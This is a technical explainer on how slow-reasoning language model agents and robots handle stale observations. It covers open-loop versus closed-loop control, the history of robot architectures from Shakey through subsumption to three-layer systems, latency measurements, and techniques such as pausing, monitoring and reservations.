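# Open-loop planning and closed-loop control for slow-thinking language model agents

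## What open-loop and closed-loop mean, and what early robots showed

A language model agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts over many steps, using a language model to choose its actions. The model is often a reasoning model, trained to write out long reasoning before it answers or acts. That reasoning takes seconds, sometimes minutes, and in many settings the world changes in the meantime. Robot builders had the same problem in the 1980s, when planning programs were too slow to keep up with changes in the rooms where their robots moved, and engineers have worked on it since.

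Suppose an agent is steering a delivery cart through a hospital. Its camera shows a bed parked on the right of the corridor and a clear lane on the left. The model reasons about the route and the width of the cart for 40 seconds, long enough for someone to walk about fifty metres, then gives the order to pass on the left. By then a porter has pushed the bed across to the left. The order fitted the camera image, but the image had become a stale observation, one that no longer describes the world when the agent acts on it. Reasoning about the same image for longer would not have helped, because the image would have been even older when the agent acted.

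Control engineers would say that the cart was running open-loop. Open-loop planning means making a plan once and executing it without revising it in response to new observations. A household heater that a timer runs from six to seven every morning works this way. Whoever set the timer based the plan on a guess about how cold the mornings would be, and the heater follows it whatever happens. The room gets stuffy on a mild day and stays cold if someone has left a window open.

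A thermostat set to 20 degrees could replace the timer. It measures the air temperature all day, switching the heater on when the reading drops below 20 and off when it rises above. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops sooner and the heater runs for longer, without the thermostat needing any information about the window. This is closed-loop control, which means choosing actions repeatedly from fresh observations so that the system can correct errors and respond to changes. The temperature readings are called feedback because they reflect the heater's effect on the air and determine what the heater does next.

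A sensor alone does not close the loop. A timer could read a thermometer at six o'clock and calculate how many minutes to run, but it would still be open-loop because it would not check the temperature again during those minutes. A thermostat does keep checking, but it reacts only once the room has cooled, whereas a timer can start early enough for the room to be warm when people get up. Acting ahead of time requires a prediction, and a plan is one way to use a prediction.

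### Where an agent's loop is open

A typical agent program repeatedly observes, reasons and acts. After each action, it passes the result, such as a new camera image or an error message, to the model for the next decision, so the loop is closed between actions. The loop is open while the model reasons, because nothing that happens during that time affects the decision. It is also open when the model chooses several steps at once and the program executes them without checking the results in between.

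The delay from reasoning adds to the delay from carrying out the plan without looking again. If the hospital agent reasons for 40 seconds and plans five ten-second moves from one photograph, the first move starts 40 seconds after the photograph was taken and the fifth starts 80 seconds after.

Often this does no harm. An agent can reason for an hour about files that nobody else edits without their changing, and a chess player without a clock loses nothing by thinking longer. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a chapter on how robot control had developed, measured "fast" and "slow" against the rate at which the environment changes, and pointed out that a planner could sit directly inside the control loop if the world changed slowly enough. In this relative sense, deliberation is computation about future actions that is slow compared with the rate at which the world changes, so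 forty seconds of reasoning counts as deliberation in the corridor but hardly does when an agent is editing those files.

### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control program into sensing, planning and execution systems. The sensing system turned sonar or camera data into a world model, a description of the surroundings inside the computer. The planner used that model and a goal to produce a plan, which the execution system carried out. In this sense-plan-act design, as Gat describes it, information flowed in one direction, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Executing a plan seemed much like running a computer program, so researchers considered it easy and therefore uninteresting. They worked almost entirely on planning and world modelling.

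The best-known robots of this kind were Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in California in the late 1960s, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse. Rodney Brooks of MIT, the design's most prominent critic, reviewed all three in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). He noted that they used the most powerful computers available and worked in specially prepared surroundings where almost nothing moved, yet were still very slow. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the world model, and relatively little into planning, so a faster planner alone would have sped them up only slightly. Shakey's experimenters did sometimes secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours.

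The Cart's slow computation could cause errors even when almost nothing around it moved. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, reported 10 to 15 minutes of computing for each short lurch forward, or 3 to 5 metres an hour. According to the thesis abstract, the Cart rolled a metre, stopped, took pictures, processed them for a long time, planned a new path, executed a little of it and paused again. Like the modern agent loop, this cycle was closed between moves and open during the computation. Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly. Outdoors, shadows shifted with the sun by up to half a metre between lurches, and the program tracked their sharp edges as if they were fixed features. As a result, its estimate of the Cart's position drifted until obstacles appeared twice on its map and a clear path seemed blocked.

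Brooks later attributed the failure to the moving shadows. Moravec himself gave several causes, including glaring white cardboard obstacles, a camera that could not handle the contrast, and something close to a trivial bug. The program already predicted where each move should have taken the Cart, but it did not use the prediction when discarding badly matched points. When Moravec added the prediction to that step and reran the program on the outdoor pictures, almost all the position errors disappeared. He had not yet been able to try the change on a live run, but the result is an early sign that a slow system can use prediction to recover some of what it loses by being slow, without computing any faster.

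Gat names two faults in sense-plan-act. Planning takes time, and the world may change in the meantime in ways that invalidate the plan. One unexpected outcome during execution can also put all the later steps in the wrong context. For example, a robot that has turned into the wrong room keeps following instructions meant for another room. Gat calls the visible symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

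Gat attributes both faults to stored information that no longer matches the world. A world model records how things were a while ago, and a plan contains expectations about how they will be. Even a marker that step four is next depends on the assumption that steps one to three worked. A language model agent halfway through its own to-do list depends on the same assumption. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* still presents a single chain from perception through reasoning to action as a bad architecture, because slow reasoning about distant goals is hard to combine with the quick reactions needed to avoid an obstacle.

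The label "open-loop" does not fully fit early robots, because by 1971 SRI had a program that checked its robot's plans during execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the program. For each point in a plan, it computed the set of facts that had to hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it checked these sets against the current world model, starting from the end of the plan, until it found one that held. It then executed the step that followed that point in the plan. This let it skip a step that events had made unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. If none of the sets held, it called the planner again.

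Fikes describes an anticipated scenario, not a real run, in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its model, then finds that the box it was looking for is somewhere else, already touching one of the others. It therefore skips a push that is no longer needed. It then finds a door closed that its model listed as open, and plans a new route through two other doors.

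So feedback did exist, but it came between actions. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, a paper about a later SRI robot called Flakey, describes how many robots, including Shakey, effectively shut off their ability to respond to new situations and goals while driving from one place to another. Only low-level feedback and emergency sensors such as collision detectors stayed active. The paper also explains that much of the information a plan needs becomes available only on the way. For example, someone driving to the airport cannot settle every lane change before leaving home. A plan with a branch for every possible traffic situation would be enormous, and most of its branches would never be used.

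### Subsumption and its limits

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed a different way to divide the control program. He acknowledged that the older design closes a feedback loop through the environment, but every piece of the chain has to be in place before the robot can do anything. His alternative, the subsumption architecture, stacked complete behaviours in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places that looked reachable. Brooks planned higher layers for planning and reasoning about objects, but he had only two layers working and a third under way. He debugged the bottom layer thoroughly, then built on top of it without altering it again.

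Each layer consisted of small, simple modules passing messages along wires. A higher layer could take over by replacing a message on its way into a lower module (suppression) or by blocking a module's output for a set time (inhibition). The wandering layer, for example, chose a new heading about every ten seconds. The bottom layer treated every object the sonars detected as if it repelled the robot, and added up the forces. A module in the wandering layer combined the total force with the chosen heading, and its output suppressed the bottom layer's command to run away.

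Layering is useful for a slow-thinking system because the robot keeps working when a higher layer is late. The higher layer can intervene only by sending replacement messages. If it sends none, the lower layers keep running and the robot still avoids obstacles, though its movement is less goal-directed. Engineers now call the fast part of such a system a reactive layer, which maps current observations to actions with little or no planning.

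Subsumption worked well for navigation. Brooks's robot ran for several hours without hitting any fixed or moving obstacles, although he conceded that the moving ones had been kept slow. Two people could herd it through a doorway. If someone stepped in front of it, it took a detour and still reached its destination. Gat recalls that the subsumption robots were "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while the sense-plan-act robots were still planning.

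Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, summed up the thinking behind this in the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, but the robot has to sense it appropriately and often enough, which is hard. Gat gives the example of a surface that reflects sonar like a mirror, so that the echo never returns and the obstacle disappears from the readings. A purely reactive robot may drive into it. A robot that remembered the obstacle from a moment ago would do better, but what it remembers can go out of date.

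The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which its builders programmed to wander around offices and collect empty soda cans. Its behaviours did not exchange messages internally. A laser system located a can-like object and drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Brooks valued the flexibility of this design. If a person put a can into the hand, the arm would retract as usual, because the robot was not following a plan that this could disrupt.

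Herbert was also very unreliable. According to Gat, there is no record of it ever completing its whole task flawlessly, and no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities by the time he wrote. Brooks lists skills Herbert demonstrated, such as following walls, recognising cans and picking them up, but gives no success rate for the full task. Gat was not a neutral judge, since he had an architecture of his own. He contrasts Herbert with two simpler robots, Tooth and Rocky III, which ran many dozens of fetching trials without failing, but he grants that Herbert's task was much harder.

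Gat tentatively suggests that subsumption stalled there because it offered no way of managing complexity. He quotes a 1991 paper by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the architecture. Their main complaint was that the layers were not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody can design a layer independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. They also found that letting behaviours communicate through the world was rarely useful, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. For example, a robot's wheels might be still because a can is within reach, or because a chair is in the way. And sometimes a lower layer should overrule a higher one, but subsumption is designed for higher layers to overrule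 lower ones.

Around 1990 several groups began putting a slow planner back on top of fast reactive control, most influentially in what became known as three-layer architectures. Brooks thought these hybrids gained a little performance from the reactive part but only postponed the limitations of the reasoning part. Gat, who could draw on several more years of work with such robots, thought both camps had claimed too much. Researchers had long assumed that planning was sufficient for intelligent behaviour in the world. Gat thought experience with robots had shown this assumption to be wrong, but did not justify concluding that planning was unnecessary.

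## Measuring whether the thinking is too slow for the task

An agent needs a fast layer beneath its planner only if its thinking is slow for the task. Thinking time runs from the observation the agent reasons about to the moment its decision is ready. Only relevant changes during that time matter. If someone in the hospital corridor straightens a picture instead of moving the bed, the order to pass on the left is still good. Judging whether the thinking is too slow therefore requires the age of the observation when the agent acts on it and the rate of changes that would have altered the decision. The age is fairly easy to measure, but the rate is much harder.

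### How old an observation is when the agent acts

The age has four parts. Sensing is the time it takes to capture an image, compress it and send it. Queueing is the time spent waiting for other work, for example on a busy network link or a server handling other people's requests. Inference is the time the model takes to compute. Execution is the time it takes to send the command and start the movement, including any wait for earlier actions to finish. Thinking time is everything up to the end of inference.

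Measuring the total delay requires only two timestamps. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) recorded when a desktop agent using Claude Opus 4.6 captured each screenshot and when it sent the resulting click or keystroke to the operating system. Over ten tasks involving files, terminal commands and web pages, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the spread matters because an agent that is usually quick enough will still be late on its slowest decisions.

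Variation in delay also causes problems for robots. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, 2026) measured the total delay from camera to motor command on a two-armed robot and found a median of 0.8 seconds. The delay varied with network and processor load. When the controller assumed too short a delay, it switched to the new plan at a point that did not match the arm's actual position, and the arm jumped. Assuming a slightly longer delay than the actual one did little harm.

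To know what to speed up, engineers have to break the total time into parts. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided inference alone into seven stages. They tested 18 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. With optional speed-ups off, one run took 77 milliseconds on the fastest model and 6.3 seconds on the slowest. Model size explained only 9 per cent of the variation. The number of computations that had to run one after another to produce the actions mattered much more. Two of the models write out reasoning before producing movements, and they spent about 91 per cent of each run generating reasoning tokens, or word fragments.

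Speeding up one stage also makes the others a larger share of the run. When Xu and colleagues optimised the model GR00T N1.7, image preparation rose from 12 to 39 per cent of the run.

### Counting the delay in control steps

A robot's controller issues commands at a fixed rate, so it helps to express thinking time as a number of commands. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay as

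d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

where δ is the thinking time, Δt is the control period (the time from one command to the next) and the brackets mean rounding down. The result is the number of commands that have to come from somewhere else because the new decision is not ready. At 50 commands a second the control period is 20 milliseconds. A model that takes 31 milliseconds misses one command and is ready for the next, so d is 1. When d is 0, the decision arrives before the next command is due, though the observation behind it may still be almost 20 milliseconds old.

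*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) calculates d for π0, a widely used robot model, at 50 commands a second. In the table, the B100 is a datacentre processor, the RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, and the Jetson Thor is a computer for use on board a robot.

| Where the model runs | Thinking time | d |
|---|---|---|
| B100, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
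| B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| B100 in a fast cloud, wired | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| B100 over 4G and a slow cloud | 273.4 ms | 13 |

The first and last rows use the same processor. About 270 of the 273 milliseconds in the last row come from the connection and the cloud service, so even an infinitely fast processor would leave d at 13.

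Jiang and Clemons (2026) estimated these times in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* using an analytical model of the hardware and the network, and real systems can be slower. Black and colleagues cite 46 milliseconds for π0 to process its input on an RTX 4090, before it generates any actions, which is more than the table gives for the whole run. On the Jetson Thor, every model in *VLA-HWBench* took at least 77 milliseconds without optional speed-ups. The table is therefore a better guide to the speeds that careful engineering could achieve than to the speed of a robot that hasn't been optimized.

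A model can also supply commands steadily even when its delay is long. Most of these models produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in each run. A model that needs two seconds to produce 50 actions generates one every 40 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a robot that uses one every 50 milliseconds. But if the robot executes the whole chunk, the last action starts about four and a half seconds after the observation it was based on. Xu and colleagues tested whether models generate actions on average at least as fast as the robot uses them, and 10 of their 19 configurations passed on the Jetson.

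### How long language model agents think

For a language model, inference time is roughly the wait before the first token plus the number of tokens divided by the speed of writing them. When the model reasons at length, writing the tokens usually takes most of that time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, found inference time close enough to proportional to token count that they used token counts as the clock in their experiments. The highest speed that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists for Claude Fable 5.1 is 69 tokens a second. At that speed, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 29 seconds and 10,000 take nearly two and a half minutes.

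The wait before the first token grows with the length of the model's input. Epoch AI, a research group, tested four models with reasoning switched off and found that the wait rose almost in proportion to input length for the two Anthropic models and along a steeper curve for the two OpenAI models. An agent that keeps its whole history in its input can therefore slow down over a long task even if it doesn't reason more at each step.

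Whole tasks take much longer than single decisions. On business projects such as building a financial model, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average time in June at 11 minutes for GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting and 23 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8. It estimated 28.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5, based on generating about 139,000 tokens at 91 a second and spending 3.1 minutes running tools. Across the models it tested, running tools took only about 12 per cent of the time. Smaller models on low reasoning settings are far quicker. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists averages of 0.6 minutes per task for GPT-6 Luna and 1.1 minutes for GPT-6.1 Terra, though on a different mix of tests.

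These totals cover many rounds of observing and acting, so they overstate the age of the latest observation. They better reflect the age of anything the agent reads once at the start and still relies on at the end, such as a price list or a colleague's draft.

### How long a plan stays valid

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and that any one of them ruins the plan. The probability that a plan is still valid after time t is then

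P(valid) = exp(−λt)

If thinking and execution take 60 seconds and one relevant change occurs every ten minutes, λt is 0.1 and the probability is about 0.90. With one change a minute, the probability drops to 0.37.

The hospital agent reasons for 40 seconds and then makes five ten-second moves. If one relevant change happens a minute on average, the probability that the plan is still valid is 0.51 when the first move starts and 0.26 when the fifth starts. Looking again between moves would help with the later moves but not the first.

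The formula implies that a plan will be valid at least 95 times in 100 only if λt stays below about 0.05, so the observation can be no older than about a twentieth of the average time between relevant changes. If the corridor changes once a minute on average, the limit is about three seconds.

Small risks add up over a long task. At the average gap between screenshot and click that Xu measured on the desktop, 50 clicks give the screen about five and a half minutes in total in which to change. If a relevant change happens every ten minutes on average, each screenshot has a 99 per cent chance of still being accurate when its click lands, but the chance that all 50 are accurate is 58 per cent.

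Real changes often do not arrive this way. They cluster, as when a ward round fills the corridor and then leaves it empty for an hour, or they follow a timetable that an agent can plan around if it knows it. Some result from the agent's own actions. Many plans also still work after a change, with a small repair. The formula is most useful for telling whether the problem is negligible or severe, and a rough guess at λ is enough for that.

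### Processes that grow worse while the agent thinks

A slow agent can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. When a server is overloaded, the programs that use it retry their failed requests, which overloads it further. If the backlog doubles every ten seconds, an agent that reasons for 40 seconds will find it 16 times larger than when it started.

The simplest mathematical description of such an unstable process is

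dx/dt = ax + u

Here x is the distance from the desired state, a is the rate at which x grows without correction, and u is the correction. Under proportional feedback, the controller pushes back in proportion to the distance it measures. With a delay τ, that measurement is out of date by τ, so u(t) = −k x(t − τ), where k is the strength of the correction.

The strength k must be greater than a, or the push cannot overcome the growth, even with fresh readings. It also has an upper limit, because the controller keeps pushing for a time τ after the process has returned to where it should be. If k is too large, x overshoots, the late response to that overshoot is stronger still, and the swings get larger. The upper limit falls as the delay grows, while the lower limit stays at a. The two limits meet when aτ equals 1, and no value of k can stabilize the process when aτ is 1 or more.

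A disturbance that doubles every ten seconds has a growth rate of 0.069 per second, so the limit on the delay is 1/0.069, or about 14 seconds. This means the disturbance must grow by a factor of less than about 2.7 during the delay. With a five-second delay, k can be up to 3.9 times the minimum, but with a 12-second delay it can be only 1.3 times the minimum, which leaves little room for error in estimating the growth rate.

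The limit applies only to proportional feedback. A controller can tolerate longer delays if it accurately predicts the present state from the old reading and the corrections it has already sent, but errors in that prediction also double every ten seconds.

Robots that have to balance are an extreme case. A weight on top of a one-metre stick tips over so fast that a small tilt grows 2.7-fold in about a third of a second. Balance depends on speed as well as position, so the simple limit is only a rough guide here. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models directly command the joints of simulated legged robots. They estimated that doing this in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models managed only 0.2 to 0.4 without any reasoning, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. They therefore paused the simulator while the model computed each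 command, to see how well the models could do if speed were not an obstacle.

### Making the world wait

The simplest way to handle slow thinking is to pause the simulator, and most language model agents learn this way. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls this a synchronous environment, in which the program asks the model for an action, waits for it, and then advances the environment by one step. In a real-time environment, the next step comes after a fixed interval, whether or not the agent has acted. The agent can then fail by not acting in time, for example when a car in a video game hits it while it is still deciding where to go. If the interval is long enough, the two kinds of environment are equivalent.

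Outside a simulator, pausing often stops the robot but not its surroundings, so it helps only if the robot is the main thing that moves. The Motubrain Team had their robot stand still or repeat its last command during each computation. On a task that involved putting food in a microwave, it scored 96 points out of 100. No other method scored higher, but it took 85 seconds, compared with 69 for the best-scoring alternative. On a conveyor belt task, it scored only 20 because the objects moved on while it computed, whereas a method that computed during movement scored 96. Each score averages only five trials, but the difference between the tasks is large and has an obvious cause. Stopping the belt as well would probably have helped, but the robot's owner would have to control the belt and accept the lost output. Pausing also requires that the machine can safely stand still, which a car in the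 fast lane cannot do.

Software usually holds something still with a lock, which prevents other programs from changing a file or database record until the holder releases it. Locks suit operations that last milliseconds. If an agent locks a shared budget for a 23-minute task, everyone else who needs to change it waits 23 minutes. On a desktop, much of what the agent depends on has no lock. Xu points out that keeping the screen unchanged between screenshot and click would mean freezing the whole operating system, which would break running applications. Browsers have the same limitation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomicity for Agents* that an outside program has no standard way to pause a live web page while the program decides what to do.

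Their alternative is to let the page change and check just before acting. While the agent plans, a monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If the record is empty when the agent is ready to act, it clicks. Otherwise the program cancels the click and alerts the user. This cuts the time during which a change can go undetected from several seconds to around a tenth of a second.

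Checking prevents wrong actions, but restarting can delay the agent's work. If the agent starts again after every relevant change, the validity formula implies that it needs exp(λt) attempts on average. With one-minute attempts and one change a minute, that is 2.7 attempts, which may be tolerable. With three changes a minute, it is 20. A monitor that reacts to irrelevant changes causes unnecessary restarts, so Jiang and colleagues had their monitor ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.

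A reservation holds one thing for a limited time while everything else can keep changing. A ticket site may keep a seat for a few minutes while the buyer pays, and the hospital could let a cart book the corridor or a lift. The hold has to outlast even the agent's slow decisions. On Xu's desktop, a ten-second hold would have covered the average gap but expired three seconds before the longest one ended.

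Scheduling changes λ but not thinking time. If the cart makes its rounds at night, when something relevant changes every ten minutes instead of every minute, its plan is still valid after 40 seconds of reasoning 94 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent. Software teams similarly stop accepting changes during a large migration. The drawback is that deliveries have to wait until night, which is fine for linen but too late for an urgent blood sample.

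### Whether computer work already waits

One objection is that most language model agents work in environments where slow thinking doesn't matter. Schneider and colleagues themselves say that the synchronous approach works well for coding and most computer use, because those environments naturally stay still until the agent acts.

For coding, this is mostly right. An agent usually edits its own copy of the files and merges the result later, so other people's changes can't disrupt its work partway through. The merge is then the check before acting. A conflict requires some rework, but this is rarely serious.

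Web pages can change while an agent is planning. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues report, an advertisement loaded late and covered the spot an agent was about to click. They tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, using layout changes, changes to data such as prices, and steps that expired. Every agent failed on at least one of these three kinds. Agents that identified a button in the page's code often coped with layout changes, while agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Identifying the button did not help when the information itself changed. In one case, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while it was planning. In another, a one-time password expired before the agent had entered it, and an agent that thinks too slowly can repeat that failure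 indefinitely.

The experiment shows that agents often do not notice changes. It provides little evidence of how common such changes are, because the researchers timed the changes on their constructed pages to fall inside the planning gap and chose real sites that were prone to change. On a quiet internal website, the objection may hold almost completely.

The longer an agent spends on a task, the more likely its information is to go out of date before it finishes. If a colleague edits a shared document once an hour on average, the document is very unlikely to change during a six-second decision. But a 23-minute task that depends on what the document said at the start has a 32 per cent chance of ending with outdated information.

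### Whether faster inference will remove the problem

The other objection is that the problem is temporary, since chips and software keep getting faster. Recent gains are large enough to take this seriously. Xu and colleagues made one robot model, π0.5, 7.2 times faster on the same onboard computer by compiling its code, switching to specialised software and using less precise numbers. Among language models, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second at its standard speed and runs about 2.5 times as fast in its fast mode.

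Black and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that robot models will become fast enough for real-time control. Most speed-up methods reduce the number of passes through the network, but the model needs at least one, and a single pass can already take longer than the control period. They also expected the best models to grow along with robot datasets, which would offset some of the speed gained from better hardware.

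Language models can also cancel out a speed gain more directly, by writing more. If a model becomes twice as fast and its users let it reason for twice as long because the answers improve, thinking time stays the same. The evidence that this is happening is thin. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 per cent. That suggests more work per task, but cost is a poor substitute for time. Fable 5.1's top listed speed of 69 tokens a second is also below the 91 that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5, though differences in how and when it measured them could explain part of the gap.

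Other results suggest the opposite. GPT-5.5 took about half as long per task as Claude Opus 4.8 and still ranked among the top five on the same projects. In the robot experiments by Berman and colleagues, extra reasoning made little difference on most tasks and sometimes seemed to hurt, so there is little reason to use faster inference for longer reasoning in that kind of work. Whether thinking times fall will depend partly on which reasoning settings users choose, since many models now have several.

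A faster model solves the problem for some tasks but not others, even if its reasoning stays the same length. A 2.5-fold speed-up would cut Fable 5's average task from 28.5 minutes only to about 13, because the time it spends running tools would not shrink. In a setting with one relevant change a minute, cutting the time from observation to finished action from 60 seconds to 24 raises the chance of a valid plan from 0.37 to 0.67, so about a third of plans would still be invalid. Ordinary desktop clicks would benefit most. If the 6.5-second gap fell to 0.65 seconds, the same rate of change would spoil only about one click in a hundred. A model directly controlling a legged robot would still be at least 20 times too slow after a tenfold speed-up.

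## How robots divide work between slow planning and fast control

If a slow model cannot issue every motor command in time, a faster program has to issue most of them, and the robot's designers must divide the decisions between the two. Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, settled on nearly the same division into three layers. The bottom layer, called the controller, runs feedback loops between sensors and motors. The top layer, the deliberator, does slow computing such as route planning. The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which of the controller's behaviours should run. Gat built one of these three-layer systems and named it ATLANTIS. Another, based on James Firby's work, became 3T, named for its three tiers.

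The earlier robots Tooth and Rocky III fetched objects reliably, but they had only fast layers, so giving either one a different errand meant rewriting its control program. With a sequencer, programmers can assign a new errand by changing when the robot uses each behaviour, while leaving the tested behaviours as they are.

Gat also argued for stopping at three layers, based on what each algorithm has to store. Some algorithms store nothing and work from current sensor readings. Others keep a memory of what has happened, and planners store predictions of what will happen. A hospital cart can swerve around a bed using only its current readings. It has to remember trying a blocked lane to avoid trying it again, and it has to predict which of two lifts will be free before choosing one. Gat kept stored information out of the layer that has to react fastest because it goes out of date. He acknowledged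 that the scheme came from observing which algorithms worked on robots, and that no deeper theory required it.

*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of 3T, including rough cycle times for its layers.

| Layer in ATLANTIS | Layer in 3T | What it stores | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Skills | As little as possible, briefly | Milliseconds |
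| Sequencer | Sequencer | Memory of what has happened | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Planner | Predictions | Seconds to tens of seconds |

These times suited the robots of the day, but the definition itself is relative to the surroundings. A vision program might belong in the sequencer on one robot and in the deliberator on another with a weaker computer. Still, he thought planners fast enough for the controller were out of reach in realistic environments.

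### Rules for the controller

Each cycle of the controller must finish within a fixed, short time, regardless of the sensor readings. A wall-following behaviour reads the distance to the wall, calculates a steering correction and starts again. If some cycles took ten times longer in a cluttered corridor, the robot would be steering from outdated readings when it most needed current ones.

Gat allows the controller to store information only if it expires after a set time, with an exception for filters that smooth noisy readings. For example, a cart might remember an obstacle for three seconds after its sonar stops detecting it. If the obstacle was a nurse who has walked away, the cart will avoid an empty patch of floor for at most three seconds. Stored information also must not make a behaviour's output jump suddenly. The sequencer is responsible for switching the robot from one way of moving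 to another.

The controller also has to detect when it has failed, which Firby called cognizant failure. This is a more modest goal than never failing, which Gat considers impossible on a real robot. Gat (1992) argues in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* that unreliable methods can make up a reliable system if the robot notices when each one fails and can try another.

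A small calculation shows how much depends on the noticing. Suppose a robot has three ways of grasping a handle, each failing with probability f, and detects a failure with probability q. If the attempts are independent, then

P(success) = (1 − f)(1 + fq + (fq)²)

When f is 0.3 and the robot detects every failure, it succeeds 97 per cent of the time. If it notices only half its failures, success drops to 82 per cent, because it often carries on as if it were holding the handle. If it notices none, it never tries the two spare methods, and success falls to 70 per cent, the same as with one method. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts are rarely independent; a greasy handle, for example, may make all three methods fail.

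### The sequencer and reactive action packages

A sequencer that simply ran through a list of behaviours would fail as soon as one of them had an unexpected result. One alternative is to work out in advance the right behaviour for every possible state. Gat objects that a robot often cannot tell which state it is in, especially when something has gone wrong, and that choosing by state alone ignores what the robot has already tried.

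*An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) proposes the reactive action package, or RAP. Each RAP pursues one goal and competes with other RAPs while the robot is running, and the same mechanism handles monitoring and replanning. In its later form, a RAP contains a test for whether the goal has been reached and several methods for reaching it, each marked with the circumstances it suits.

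Bonasso and colleagues give the example of a repair robot attaching itself to a spacecraft. The RAP succeeds when the robot is docked. The robot approaches the hull, then attaches with a magnet if the hull is magnetic or grips it if not. In both cases the RAP then waits for a signal from an event monitor, a small program in the skill layer that checks the sensors for a particular condition. The robot therefore moves on only when its sensors indicate that it has docked, not as soon as it has sent the command to dock.

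An earlier paper with the same title, by Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues, describes the program that runs the RAPs. The program loops continuously, adding new goals to an agenda and removing those that have succeeded or failed. It breaks large RAPs into smaller ones until it reaches skills it can switch on, then listens for events. It never searches through possible futures. Gat bars the sequencer from any computation that is slow relative to how fast the environment changes, which usually rules out search and prediction.

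Several 3T robots worked without a planner. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a robot spent 30 to 40 minutes at a time looking for people in shirts of particular colours. Its programmers would flash the colour and then hide it, and the robot would stop, investigate and resume its search. At the University of Chicago, a robot called Chip picked up hundreds of pieces of rubbish over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty. These results come from the robots' builders, who give no failure rates, but the tasks were long and many small things could go wrong.

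These robots could not plan ahead. A sequencer can unload a camera or drive to a site, but it has no good way to determine that reordering the jobs would save a tool change, or that a low battery makes the last job impossible.

Bonasso and colleagues assigned work to layers first by how quickly it had to be done, so obstacle avoidance has to be a skill, while route planning has to go in a higher layer. They also considered the amount of data involved. Skills exchange whole images and streams of sonar readings, but mostly send the sequencer short notices of events. Because so little data passes between the layers, they can run on separate computers. Skills have to be compiled in advance, so a routine that a human operator may want to alter while the robot is running belongs in a higher layer.

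### Orders from the planner, or answers to questions

The deliberator can take as long as it needs. In Gat's definition, several behaviours may start and finish between the time it is called and the time it returns a result. It therefore has to run as a separate process, and the designers have to decide what the rest of the robot does with a result that arrives late.

In 3T the planner normally leads. It turns the day's goals into a list of tasks, finds a RAP that achieves each one, hands it to the sequencer and monitors the result. In a simulated space station, a robot found that the fixture it was due to attach to was broken. The sequencer picked another from a list without involving the planner. In some cases the new position was also convenient for the next job, so the planner dropped a move from the plan. If an arm failed, the sequencer substituted the other one and the planner reassigned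 later tasks. The planner abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock only after enough failures.

In ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls deliberation: it starts a deliberative computation when it needs one and can stop it before it finishes. The result goes into a database, and the sequencer may use it as advice. Gat tested this on Robbie, a large outdoor rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that moved at about two metres a minute. Robbie had reached the first of three goals and was heading for the second when new camera data showed that the third would be easier to reach. The deliberator, which had been running throughout, produced advice to switch goals, and the sequencer followed it. The navigation program needed to choose a new heading only about three times a minute, because the rover was slow and nothing around it moved.

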